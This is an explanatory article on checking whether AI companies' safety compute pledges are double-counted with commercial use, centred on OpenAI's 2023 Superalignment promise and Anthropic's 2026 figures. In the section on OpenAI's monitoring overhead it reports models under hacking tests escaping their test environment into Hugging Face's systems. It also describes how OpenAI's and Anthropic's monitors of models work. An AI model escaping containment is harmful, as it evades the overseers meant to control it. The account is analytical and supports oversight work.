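# Verifying that AI safety spending pledges are not double-counted with commercial use

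## What does it mean to count safety spending twice?

A safety pledge is an AI company's public promise to devote a stated amount or share of its computing power, money or staff to AI safety. AI safety here means work that makes AI models less likely to cause harm or that finds out whether they would. In 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research. But the same chips, people and software also build and run the products a company sells. Double counting means counting one resource in full towards two purposes or two promises.

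Suppose a company reports that 20 percent of its computing went to safety. Most readers will assume that the other 80 percent covered all its other work. If half of the safety work was also product work, and the company counts that half under both, then only 10 percent went solely to safety, and the company's categories add up to 110 percent. Readers can't detect this overlap from the safety figure alone.

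### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train, test and run AI models. At large scale, it often consists of thousands of specialised chips, many of them GPUs (graphics processing units), linked into a cluster inside a data centre that draws a great deal of power, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes more compute than any other part of development. Once the model is deployed, the company can run many copies of it at once.

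Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute is easy to measure, report and verify, which helps explain why people who want checkable promises tend to ask for them in terms of compute. But that conclusion is about the quantity of compute, and it is much easier to establish how many chips ran, and for how long, than what they were used for.

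Even the quantity depends on the unit. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved or used for one hour. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, are the single arithmetical steps that a chip performs. And a company can simply add up what it paid. Take an invented company with 1,000 chips, 600 of an older kind and 400 of a newer kind that costs three times as much per hour and works four times as fast. The safety team has 100 of the older chips. Its share of one hour's compute could be any of these:

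| What the company counts | Safety team | Whole company | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours reserved | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Money, at $1 per hour for an older chip and $3 for a newer one | $100 | $1,800 | 5.6% |
| Operations possible at full speed (older chip = 1, newer chip = 4) | 100 | 2,200 | 4.5% |
| Operations performed, if the safety chips run at half speed and the rest at full speed | 50 | 2,150 | 2.3% |

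All four figures are true, though the largest is more than four times the smallest. The last row matters because research often consists of many small experiments, and chips may sit idle between them.

Real companies also use a mix of chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US market regulator before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), from Tom's Hardware, reports that the company runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. When demand exceeds the capacity it has under contract, Anthropic buys short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit. If a company ran its safety experiments on that more expensive capacity, safety's share of the money would rise above its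 share of the hours, with no more work done.

The *Issue Brief* on training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accepts two ways to count operations. A developer can calculate the number from the model's design, or multiply the chip-days used by the chip's peak speed. The second method assumes that every chip runs at top speed, so it doesn't account for idle time, and neither does the third row of the table. The Forum also recommends leaving out versions of a model that a developer trains and then discards. This rule suits the Forum's purpose of estimating how capable one finished model is likely to be, but it would exclude a good deal of real research from a safety pledge, since many experiments never end up in a released model.

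A share needs a base as well. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The base leaves out the compute that serves customers. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and on that proportion the same safety work comes to some 4 percent of the whole. (This is rough, since it joins one week's estimate to six months of spending.)

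A pledge to spend a fixed amount on safety becomes a smaller share of a company's spending as that spending grows. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's filing, which shows that the company's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled within a year, from $1.39 billion in the spring of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the spring of 2026. A fixed pledge equal to 20% of the earlier bill would be 5% of the later one.

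### Three uses for the same chips

Gan divides the compute of a frontier company, one that builds the most capable models of its day, into three uses. Customer inference runs finished models to answer paying or outside users. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. In his model, every unit of compute goes to exactly one of the three, so a company that moves a percentage point into safety must take it from customer inference or capability research. He assumes a starting split of 50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety research and 45 percent customer inference.

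Safety work and commercial use compete for compute because it is scarce and a company can switch much of it from one job to another. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and adds that, according to the company, demand has historically exceeded capacity.

Published accounts do not divide spending neatly into the three uses. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That breakdown does not list safety research separately.

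A finer breakdown by type of work would be of limited help, because the same type of work can serve either safety or commercial purposes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report how many computing operations they use for each of seven activities: pre-training (the first long run on bulk data), mid-training, post-training (later adjustment of the model's behaviour), evaluation, experimentation, internal inference such as coding agents, and external deployment. Developers use post-training both to teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to make it a more agreeable assistant. An evaluation may test whether a model can break into computers or whether it beats a rival's product. The paper expects that frontier companies already track their compute meticulously to control costs and plan, and says the main difficulty is sorting uses into categories.

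A joint cost is a single cost that serves two or more purposes. When a company trains a large model that its safety researchers will study and its customers will use, the training bill is a joint cost, and no part of it is naturally the safety part.

Gan's rule of one use per unit excludes this, so he separately treats the cases in which safety work also makes models more capable. He simulates a regulator that must fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. In his main case, where customers can use all the compute that a finished research programme frees, this ignorance raises the risk of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability would remove all of that added risk, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would remove none of it. The risk levels come from an assumed scenario and deserve little weight as forecasts,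 but their ranking suggests that classifying the work correctly can be more useful than knowing how well it succeeds.

### Four faults that go by one name

People use "double counting" for at least four different things.

1. One resource counted for two purposes: a company spends 1,000 GPU-hours training a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and enters all 1,000 in its safety total and all 1,000 in its product total.
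2. One resource counted towards two promises: a company promises 10,000 GPU-hours of safety testing to a government and another 10,000 to a research charity, then runs 10,000 and reports them to both.
3. Existing work relabelled as safety: a team that has screened the company's chatbot for offensive answers for three years becomes the "safety team" a month after the pledge, and its old budget counts as fulfilment.
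4. One gift counted by giver and receiver: a cloud company gives a safety laboratory $1 million in compute credits and reports $1 million of safety spending, and the laboratory reports $1 million of safety spending when it uses them.

The filter in the first example may involve no false statement at all. It protects the public, and it also makes the product easier to sell to a cautious business. The error arises when somebody adds the two totals together, or takes the safety total for resources that the business went without. The name for what the two totals share is overlap: the part of the claimed safety resources that the company also claims for commercial use. (A later section gives the formulas.)

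Joint cost and overlap are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A cost is joint when the work serves both safety and products, while overlap occurs when a company counts the same spending in both its safety and product totals. If a company counts the full cost of the filter as safety spending and none of it as product spending, the cost is joint but there is no overlap. If it counts a purely commercial training run in both totals, there is overlap without a joint cost, and the company has also falsely claimed the run as safety spending.

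A company can count the same GPU-hours towards two promises even if it used every hour for safety. The government and the charity each believe they obtained 10,000 GPU-hours, but together they obtained only 10,000 of the 20,000 the company promised. Whether this breaks a promise depends on the wording. A company that promises 10 percent of its compute to safety, and separately 5 percent to outside testing, may properly intend the 5 percent to be part of the 10. The word "another" in the example rules out that reading.

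Relabelling doesn't change what the company does, even if each hour is counted only once and screening for offensive answers might pass as safety work under a reasonable definition. Additionality is the extent to which a pledge causes spending that would not have happened without it, and spending on the renamed team has none. The team's work counts twice only in a loose sense, first as ordinary business and then as work done to fulfil the pledge.

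The gift of credits is different because both organisations' books can be right. The error appears when a journalist or a ministry adds up the whole industry's safety spending and counts $1 million of compute as $2 million. Close ties between companies make this easy to do by accident. For example, Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). To rule out double counting among them, a checker would need records from more than one company, though these ties are not evidence that any of them has reported the same safety money twice.

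### Three questions for a checker

Checking a pledge means finding out whether the company used the resource, whether that use was for safety, and whether the company would have used it that way without the pledge. A yes to one question is weak support for a yes to the next, and each question needs a different kind of evidence.

Use is the easiest to check. A checker can compare the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips with cloud providers' invoices and the number of chips installed. The main risk is counting reserved chips as used. A company can reserve 1,000 chips for a safety team too small to keep them busy. It will have spent the money and can report the GPU-hours, even though the chips performed few operations.

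Logs and invoices are only weak evidence of a project's purpose. Gan cites earlier research in which cloud providers could see whether a customer's job was training or inference, and notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Two training runs, one to make a model refuse requests for poison recipes and one to make it write tidier code, can use the same chips for the same number of hours. To tell them apart, a checker has to read the project plan, look at the data and results, and apply a definition of safety set in advance. Because this requires judging the project's content, two honest checkers may disagree about the same project.

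Additionality depends on what the company would have done without the pledge, so records of what it did cannot settle the question. The checker also needs evidence of the company's earlier intentions, such as budgets and plans from before the pledge. Some of this evidence should exist, since *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that pre-training requires months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. Companies also commit to much of their compute long before they use it (Anthropic says most of its supply comes under multi-year contracts, according to Gan), so a pledge can do little to increase their total compute in the short run. Extra safety compute then has to come from customer use, capability research or idle chips, and the checker can look for a drop in one of these.

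Growth makes the comparison harder. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a company that keeps safety at 5 percent of its compute uses twice as much for safety after half a year. It could truthfully announce that doubling without having changed its priorities. Old plans are also imperfect evidence, because managers who expect to make a pledge have a reason to plan less safety spending beforehand.

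In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as a public measure. It also said Anthropic planned to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access to internal systems and data, to monitor such figures. Evaluators with that access could examine both use and purpose. To judge additionality, they would also need to know what the company had intended before it made its pledge. If the pledge predates their arrival, they would have to rely on whatever records the company kept of its plans.

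## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new research team that would study how to make superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI systems much smarter than humans, follow human intent. Researchers call this problem alignment. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving it, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

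The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

### Reports and replies, 2024 to 2026

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members of the team, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Within days, Fortune magazine published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), which cited half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

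Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and that between reviews researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. They said executives routinely refused the team's flex requests, even though the team's total budget was far below the promised level. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

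Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the general complaint, though he gave no percentage.

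OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already answered Leike on social media. They thanked him and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. On the day Kahn's report appeared, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update for an international summit in Seoul, in which it wrote that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI".

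On July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. Their question omitted the promise's limit to compute "secured to date" and its four-year period, and referred to "AI safety" where OpenAI had written about superintelligence.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarises his answer as a promise to keep allocating 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon's own wording was closer to the original pledge on one point, referring to at least 20 percent of the resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023. He added that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety work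 across OpenAI, not a single team.

Altman's wording was looser the next day. In a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced, he promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety work throughout OpenAI, introducing this with "as we said last july". A reader would naturally take that to mean a share of whatever OpenAI owned at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported it that way, as a pledge of at least 20 percent of "its computing resources".

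The team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's report on an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The newsletter thezvi quotes a longer excerpt in *OpenAI #16*. In it, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it gave the figure as a share of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team said that most of its allocation was on the oldest cluster "with the worst chips". If the sources were counting chips or hours, the team's share of the operations performed would have been even lower.

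The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for commercial work, which OpenAI disputes. According to the same passage, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

Kahn and The New Yorker may have relied on some of the same sources, so their reports can't be treated as fully independent. Both describe the team's share as small. In its recorded replies, OpenAI addressed whom the promise was for and which chips the team got. Neither Altman's post nor Bloomberg's account of Kwon's letter includes a figure for how much compute safety work had used.

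### Did the recipient change?

Kwon's claim that the promise was never for one team has some support in the 2023 text. OpenAI announced the team and promised the compute "to this effort" in the first paragraph, so Kahn and Tech Brew understandably took the team to be the recipient. But further down, OpenAI assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said it expected "many teams to contribute". On a strict reading, compute that another team used for superintelligence alignment would have counted toward the promise from the beginning.

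The larger change was in the kind of work covered. The 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" includes all of this work.

For double counting, which safety work the promise covers matters more than which team held the chips. OpenAI would have to do much of the safety work on current models anyway, since customers won't buy an assistant that helps people make weapons or insults them. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and, before making any pledge, uses 3 to align future systems and 9 to make its current products safe. If it then promises 20 units for aligning future systems alone, it has to add 17. If the promise covers all safety work, it has to add only 8, because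 the 9 units of product safety count towards the pledge, even though they may also appear in the product budget.

Even the narrower wording did not rule out double-counting. OpenAI expected contributions to range "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment", and a team that builds an alignment method into a released product is also doing product work. Some of the research was also not new. Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team moved into Superalignment, as AIwire reported from a post by Leike, so the new team may have used some compute that the old one would have used without any pledge.

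### A fixed base and a growing fleet

News outlets disagreed from the first week about what the 20 percent was a percentage of. The Decoder described it as a share of "today's secured computing power", which means what OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The South China Morning Post described it as a share of the compute power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include capacity under contract for later delivery. OpenAI's own sentence can be read either way, because a company can secure chips long before it switches them on.

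The amount due each year was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, where one unit is a fixed block of chips running for a year, and its fleet then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The growth rate is invented, though Anthropic's compute bill grew faster than that between 2025 and 2026. The table compares promises of 20 units every year, 20 units in total, and 20 percent of the fleet as it grows.

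| Year | Whole fleet | 20 units every year | 20 units in all, spread evenly | 20 percent of the current fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 units (20%) | 5 units (5%) | 20 units |
| 2 | 250 | 20 units (8%) | 5 units (2%) | 50 units |
| 3 | 625 | 20 units (3.2%) | 5 units (0.8%) | 125 units |
| 4 | 1,562.5 | 20 units (1.28%) | 5 units (0.32%) | 312.5 units |
| All four | 2,537.5 | 80 units (3.2%) | 20 units (0.8%) | 507.5 units |

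If the base is fixed, the share falls by a factor of 2.5 each year as the company's total compute grows. The most generous reading gives safety about 25 times as much compute as the least generous one, but a company could describe all three readings as "20 percent of our compute" and no outsider could correct it.

A company that delayed most of its pledge could give safety 1 unit of compute in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. Safety's share of its compute would be 1 percent, 0.4 percent and 0.16 percent in the first three years, then about 1.1 percent in the fourth.

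A fixed base is defensible because in July 2023 OpenAI could not know how many chips it would have in 2027, and a known quantity is easier to budget for than a share of an unknown one. It also protects the researchers if the company shrinks. The quantity was large for the time. The New Yorker, in the passage thezvi quotes, put its potential value at more than a billion dollars. But people misstate the pledge when they repeat it as a lasting share of the company's compute, as the senators did and as Altman's post encouraged.

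Whether The New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent falls short of the promise, and by how much, also depends on how the promise is read. If OpenAI promised 20 units a year and the fleet is still at 100 units, the shortfall in the first year is at least 90 percent. If it promised 20 units spread evenly over four years, the team should have had 5 units a year, and 1 to 2 percent of the original fleet is well short of that too. But the sources didn't say what date their share of "the company's compute" referred to. By the end of the example's first year, the fleet is approaching 250 units, and 2 percent of 250 is 5 units, as much as an even spread requires. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, 1 or 2 percent was on schedule.

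The evidence weighs against the last defence, that OpenAI planned to catch up later. A company with such a plan would have had reason to tell the team, and Kahn's source said OpenAI never did. Murati also reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to meet it by 2027.

### What a pledge has to define

OpenAI's promise lacked a full definition of at least six terms, and the restatements of 2024 loosened several of them.

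| Term | July 2023 announcement | Summer 2024 restatements | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute secured to date, with no amount | Kwon: resources OpenAI had secured; Altman: "the computing resources" | The size of the base, and whether it included chips on order |
| Period | The next four years | Kwon: several years; Altman: none | How much was due in each year |
| Recipient | Work on superintelligence alignment, with one lead team and many contributors | The entire company | Which teams' use counts |
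| Qualifying work | Superintelligence alignment | Safety efforts in general | Whether work that also serves a product counts in full |
| Unit | "Compute" | "Computing resources" | GPU-hours, operations or money, and how to weigh old chips against new ones |
| Checker | None | Kwon: a company committee reviewing OpenAI's processes and policies | Who may see the records, and what they must publish |

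OpenAI set a test for the research in a footnote to the 2023 announcement, where it wrote that solving the problem includes giving evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community. It set no such test for the compute, which would have been easier to measure. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards.

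The recipient needs a definition that still applies after a reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that, after breaking up Superalignment, OpenAI also broke up its preparedness team and its team for AGI readiness (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person across most tasks). In July 2026 the company folded safety into its research division. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, told employees it was important "that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development", according to The Next Web. This may well be good for safety, since researchers working beside model builders can influence a model earlier, but it also removes the separate budget line that would have made the allocation easy to trace.

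### Which readings could outsiders test?

Kahn's article assumes that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of its July 2023 compute each year. Reporters could check whether OpenAI kept that promise because the team's members know roughly how much they received, and rough testimony is enough to distinguish 1 or 2 percent from 20 percent. On the available evidence, OpenAI did not keep the promise in that form.

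To test whether OpenAI spread the 20 units evenly over four years, an outsider would need to know the size of the base in July 2023 and the team's allocation in each quarter. OpenAI's announcement did not give the size of the base. Rough percentages from former staff can't distinguish 5 units a year from 3 when the fleet is growing this fast.

OpenAI's promise comes due mostly in its fourth year, so nobody can finish testing it before July 2027. By then the original team will have been gone for three years, so the test could only cover superintelligence alignment work done elsewhere in the company.

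Outsiders could not test the 2024 reading of the pledge as company-wide. Former members of Superalignment could describe what their own team lacked, but they could not add up the compute that every other team used for safety, and no public definition settled which of that work should count. A rejected GPU request from one team is weak evidence about the total. Outsiders might estimate OpenAI's total current compute from its chip purchases and data centres, and then calculate 20 percent of it, but they would still have no way to measure how much was used for safety.

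The senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to safety research. Kwon answered that it did, so the senators did not get a percentage.

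## What do AI companies now say they spend on safety?

Two years after the senators asked OpenAI for a percentage, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published percentages about safety and compute. None of the three percentages in the table is a share of all the compute a company uses.

| Company and date | Figure | Percentage of what | What counts | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 18, 2026 | About 20% | Inference compute that a new system monitors | Running the monitoring system | OpenAI's own estimate |
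| Anthropic, September 17, 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research and development, July 13 to 20 | Work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations | Anthropic's own estimate; it plans to admit outside evaluators |
| Anthropic, September 17, 2026 | About 12% | The part of that research compute that AI agents direct | The same kinds of work | The same |

### Anthropic's 6 and 12 percent

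Anthropic's count of safety work included alignment, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that if compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and that the company therefore calls its figures conservative.

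Suppose a company's research uses 100 units of compute: 6 on work mainly about safety, 89 on work mainly about capability, and 5 on work that serves both equally. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6 percent. It would be 8.5 percent if half of the work that serves both counted as safety, and 11 percent if all of it did.

But the rule is conservative only about ties. If Anthropic sorts projects by their main purpose, a project that is three-fifths safety and two-fifths capability counts entirely toward the safety total. If all 6 units in the example came from such projects, 2.4 of them would have served capability.

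The 12 percent is safety's share of the research directed by AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task with little supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives it alongside safety's 6 percent share of all AI research and development. The 6 percent already includes the safety work behind the 12 percent, because agent-directed research is part of all research. Together, the figures imply that agents direct at most half of the research compute, since otherwise their safety work alone would exceed 6 percent of the total. If agents directed a quarter, their safety work would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points, and safety's share of the remaining research would be 4 percent.

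News reports have already described safety spending figures imprecisely. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". A reader would take "computing resources" to include the compute that serves customers, but if that compute is included, the share is probably nearer 4 percent. The figure may not include safety monitoring at all.

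One week is also a small sample for a company whose compute use is uneven. If safety uses 6 of 100 units of research compute and a large training run then adds 50, safety's share drops to 4 percent until the run ends, even though safety still uses 6 units. Anthropic plans to publish the numbers regularly, which would help.

Safety's share of research can be misleading because it can rise even when the amount of safety research does not. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies agree to slow the development of the most capable models. Suppose a company with 6 units of safety research halved its other research from 94 units to 47. Safety's share would rise from 6 percent to 11.3 percent. That might please people who want slower development, but it would not fulfil a promise to do more safety research.

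Compute is also a poor measure of work that depends mostly on people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic itself says that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A hypothetical company could have 15 percent of its researchers working on safety while they used only 6 percent of its research compute. So a low compute share is weak evidence that a company neglects safety. Anthropic's 6 percent is also hard to compare with outside targets. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's figure looks far below that, but a budget includes salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic counted.

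Outsiders have assessed a related measure at Anthropic, how much its research has accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself in a November 2026 report. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's part below 50 percent, because a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive, and that compute also speeds up the research. METR and Tadepalli reached very different percentages because they treated the growth of Anthropic's research compute differently, so an outside check of the safety share may not end the argument either.

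### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI's 20 percent figure refers to the compute used to run its new safety monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and expanding its monitoring.

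OpenAI's monitoring system reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to AI agents that investigate and can page OpenAI's staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in time. The system covers all inference with Astra, as well as all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

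OpenAI says its monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference here means running a model for any purpose, including research and training. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI is not devoting 20 percent of its GPUs, budget or researchers to alignment, and that the overhead depends heavily on the workload. Its full headline nevertheless claims that AI companies already devote 20 percent of their resources to the problem.

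Monitoring with a 20 percent overhead can take at most 16.7 percent of a company's compute. If a company monitored all 100 units of its other compute, it would need 20 more for the monitoring, or 20 out of 120. The real share is likely much lower, because OpenAI's rules leave out much of its work. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors.

An invented company has 100 units of compute and uses half for customers and half for research. Of the 50 research units, 30 go to inference that the company monitors. Monitoring adds an overhead of 20 percent, or 6 units, which leaves 14 units for other research. The company's safety researchers use 3 units, all of them within the monitored 30. How much compute goes to safety?

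| How the company classifies monitoring | Safety total | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a cost of making the product | 3 units | 3% | 6% |
| According to the work it monitors | 3.6 units | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| As safety spending | 9 units | 9% | 18% |

In the middle row, a tenth of the monitored work is safety research, so a tenth of the 6 monitoring units also counts as safety. A company could move from the top row to the bottom row by changing a definition, then announce that it had tripled its safety compute.

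The company could defend either counting the 6 units as safety spending or leaving them out. They are used to catch dangerous behaviour and produce nothing the company can sell. But if the company would not dare to run the other 30 units without monitoring, the 6 are part of the cost of those 30, much as a chemical plant's pressure valves are part of the cost of its chemicals. The next section discusses whether monitoring is safety work at all. The company double-counts the 6 units if it reports 9 units of safety spending and also includes the 6 in its reported spending on product development.

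An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. That doesn't settle whether it is safety spending or commercial spending, since companies regularly pay for product development long before customers do. OpenAI had not released Astra when it announced the rule. If the rule still applied once customers were using Astra, the same system would be monitoring paid work, and its cost would look much more like a cost of serving customers.

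The two-week pause is even harder to include in a safety total. Delaying a model can cost a company far more than monitoring it, because the company may lose sales and fall behind rivals, but a delay uses no compute. Only the work done on the freed chips appears in the records. OpenAI said it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Those could count as safety compute, but if OpenAI had left the chips idle, the pause would have added nothing to its safety share.

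### Safety in Anthropic's accounts

A prospectus ought to be more reliable than a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements in it. In its prospectus, Anthropic divides its spending into three main categories, according to Tom's Hardware. Cost of revenue is the compute for running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and for research into new models, plus the company's internal use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that resellers take.

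None of these categories is for safety, and safety work probably falls into at least two of them. An interpretability experiment would belong to research and development, along with the training run for the next model. The compute for a filter that checks customers' requests for signs of weapon-making would most naturally fall under cost of revenue, because the filter runs whenever a customer uses Claude. Calculating Anthropic's safety total would require taking parts of both categories, and the filing doesn't show how large those parts are. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it decides the split of its compute between training, research and serving customers.

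Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 62 percent and 73 percent for everything else. The 73 percent figure is higher than the 66 percent from Tom's Hardware because it includes free users.

The 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work as well as research that makes models more capable. Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customer services or from capability research. In his model, capability research is the cheaper source whenever it takes more than 64 percent of compute, regardless of how much compute customers could use. The 73 percent is above that threshold, but Gan warns that capability research's true share could be below it.

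A rough calculation supports the warning. Research and internal use took between 66 and 73 percent of the bill, depending on how much free users cost. If 6 percent of that was safety work, as in Anthropic's July week, the rest comes to between 62 and 69 percent, a range that includes values above and below Gan's threshold even before internal use is subtracted. The lack of a separate figure for safety spending can therefore change the answer to a policy question, as well as affecting Anthropic's reputation.

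If 6 percent of at least $5.93 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent at least about $360 million on safety compute in six months. This estimate assumes that one week was typical of the half-year and that a safety GPU-hour cost the same as any other. It also applies the percentage to a category that includes internal use, which Anthropic may have excluded when calculating the percentage.

Companies also have reason to describe the same spending differently to different readers. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. Investors tend to prefer spending that earns money, while readers of the September post wanted to know how much the company gives up. Anthropic could describe a monitoring system to investors as a product feature and to those readers as a safety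 effort. There is no evidence that it has reported any particular cost both ways, but its published categories would not reveal it if it had.

### Adding and comparing the figures

The published percentages can't be added together to get 38 percent because they are shares of different totals. A hypothetical company with 100 units of compute could match all three. It uses 50 units for research, and 6 percent of those, or 3 units, go to safety. If AI agents direct 10 of the 50 research units and use 12 percent of them for safety, those 1.2 units are already included in the 3. Monitoring adds another 6 units if the definition of safety includes it, and none otherwise. The company therefore spends between 3 and 9 percent of its compute on safety.

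The figures of 20 for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic also do not show that OpenAI spends more than three times as much on safety. OpenAI's figure may consist entirely of monitoring, which Anthropic's may leave out even though Anthropic runs a monitoring system too. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and according to Mint every action they take passes through a monitor first. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Checking more than a billion decisions a month must take some compute, but monitoring is not among the examples of safety work that Infobae lists.

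Even if two companies reported the same share of research compute for safety, their shares of total compute spending could differ widely. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A constant 6 percent of research compute would therefore have been 4.5 percent of the total in 2024 and 3 percent in 2025.

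Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) use. Each estimate covers research, training and inference together. For Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, an outsider could use these estimates as the total when calculating the share of compute that goes to safety, but the safety amount would still have to come from the companies' own records.

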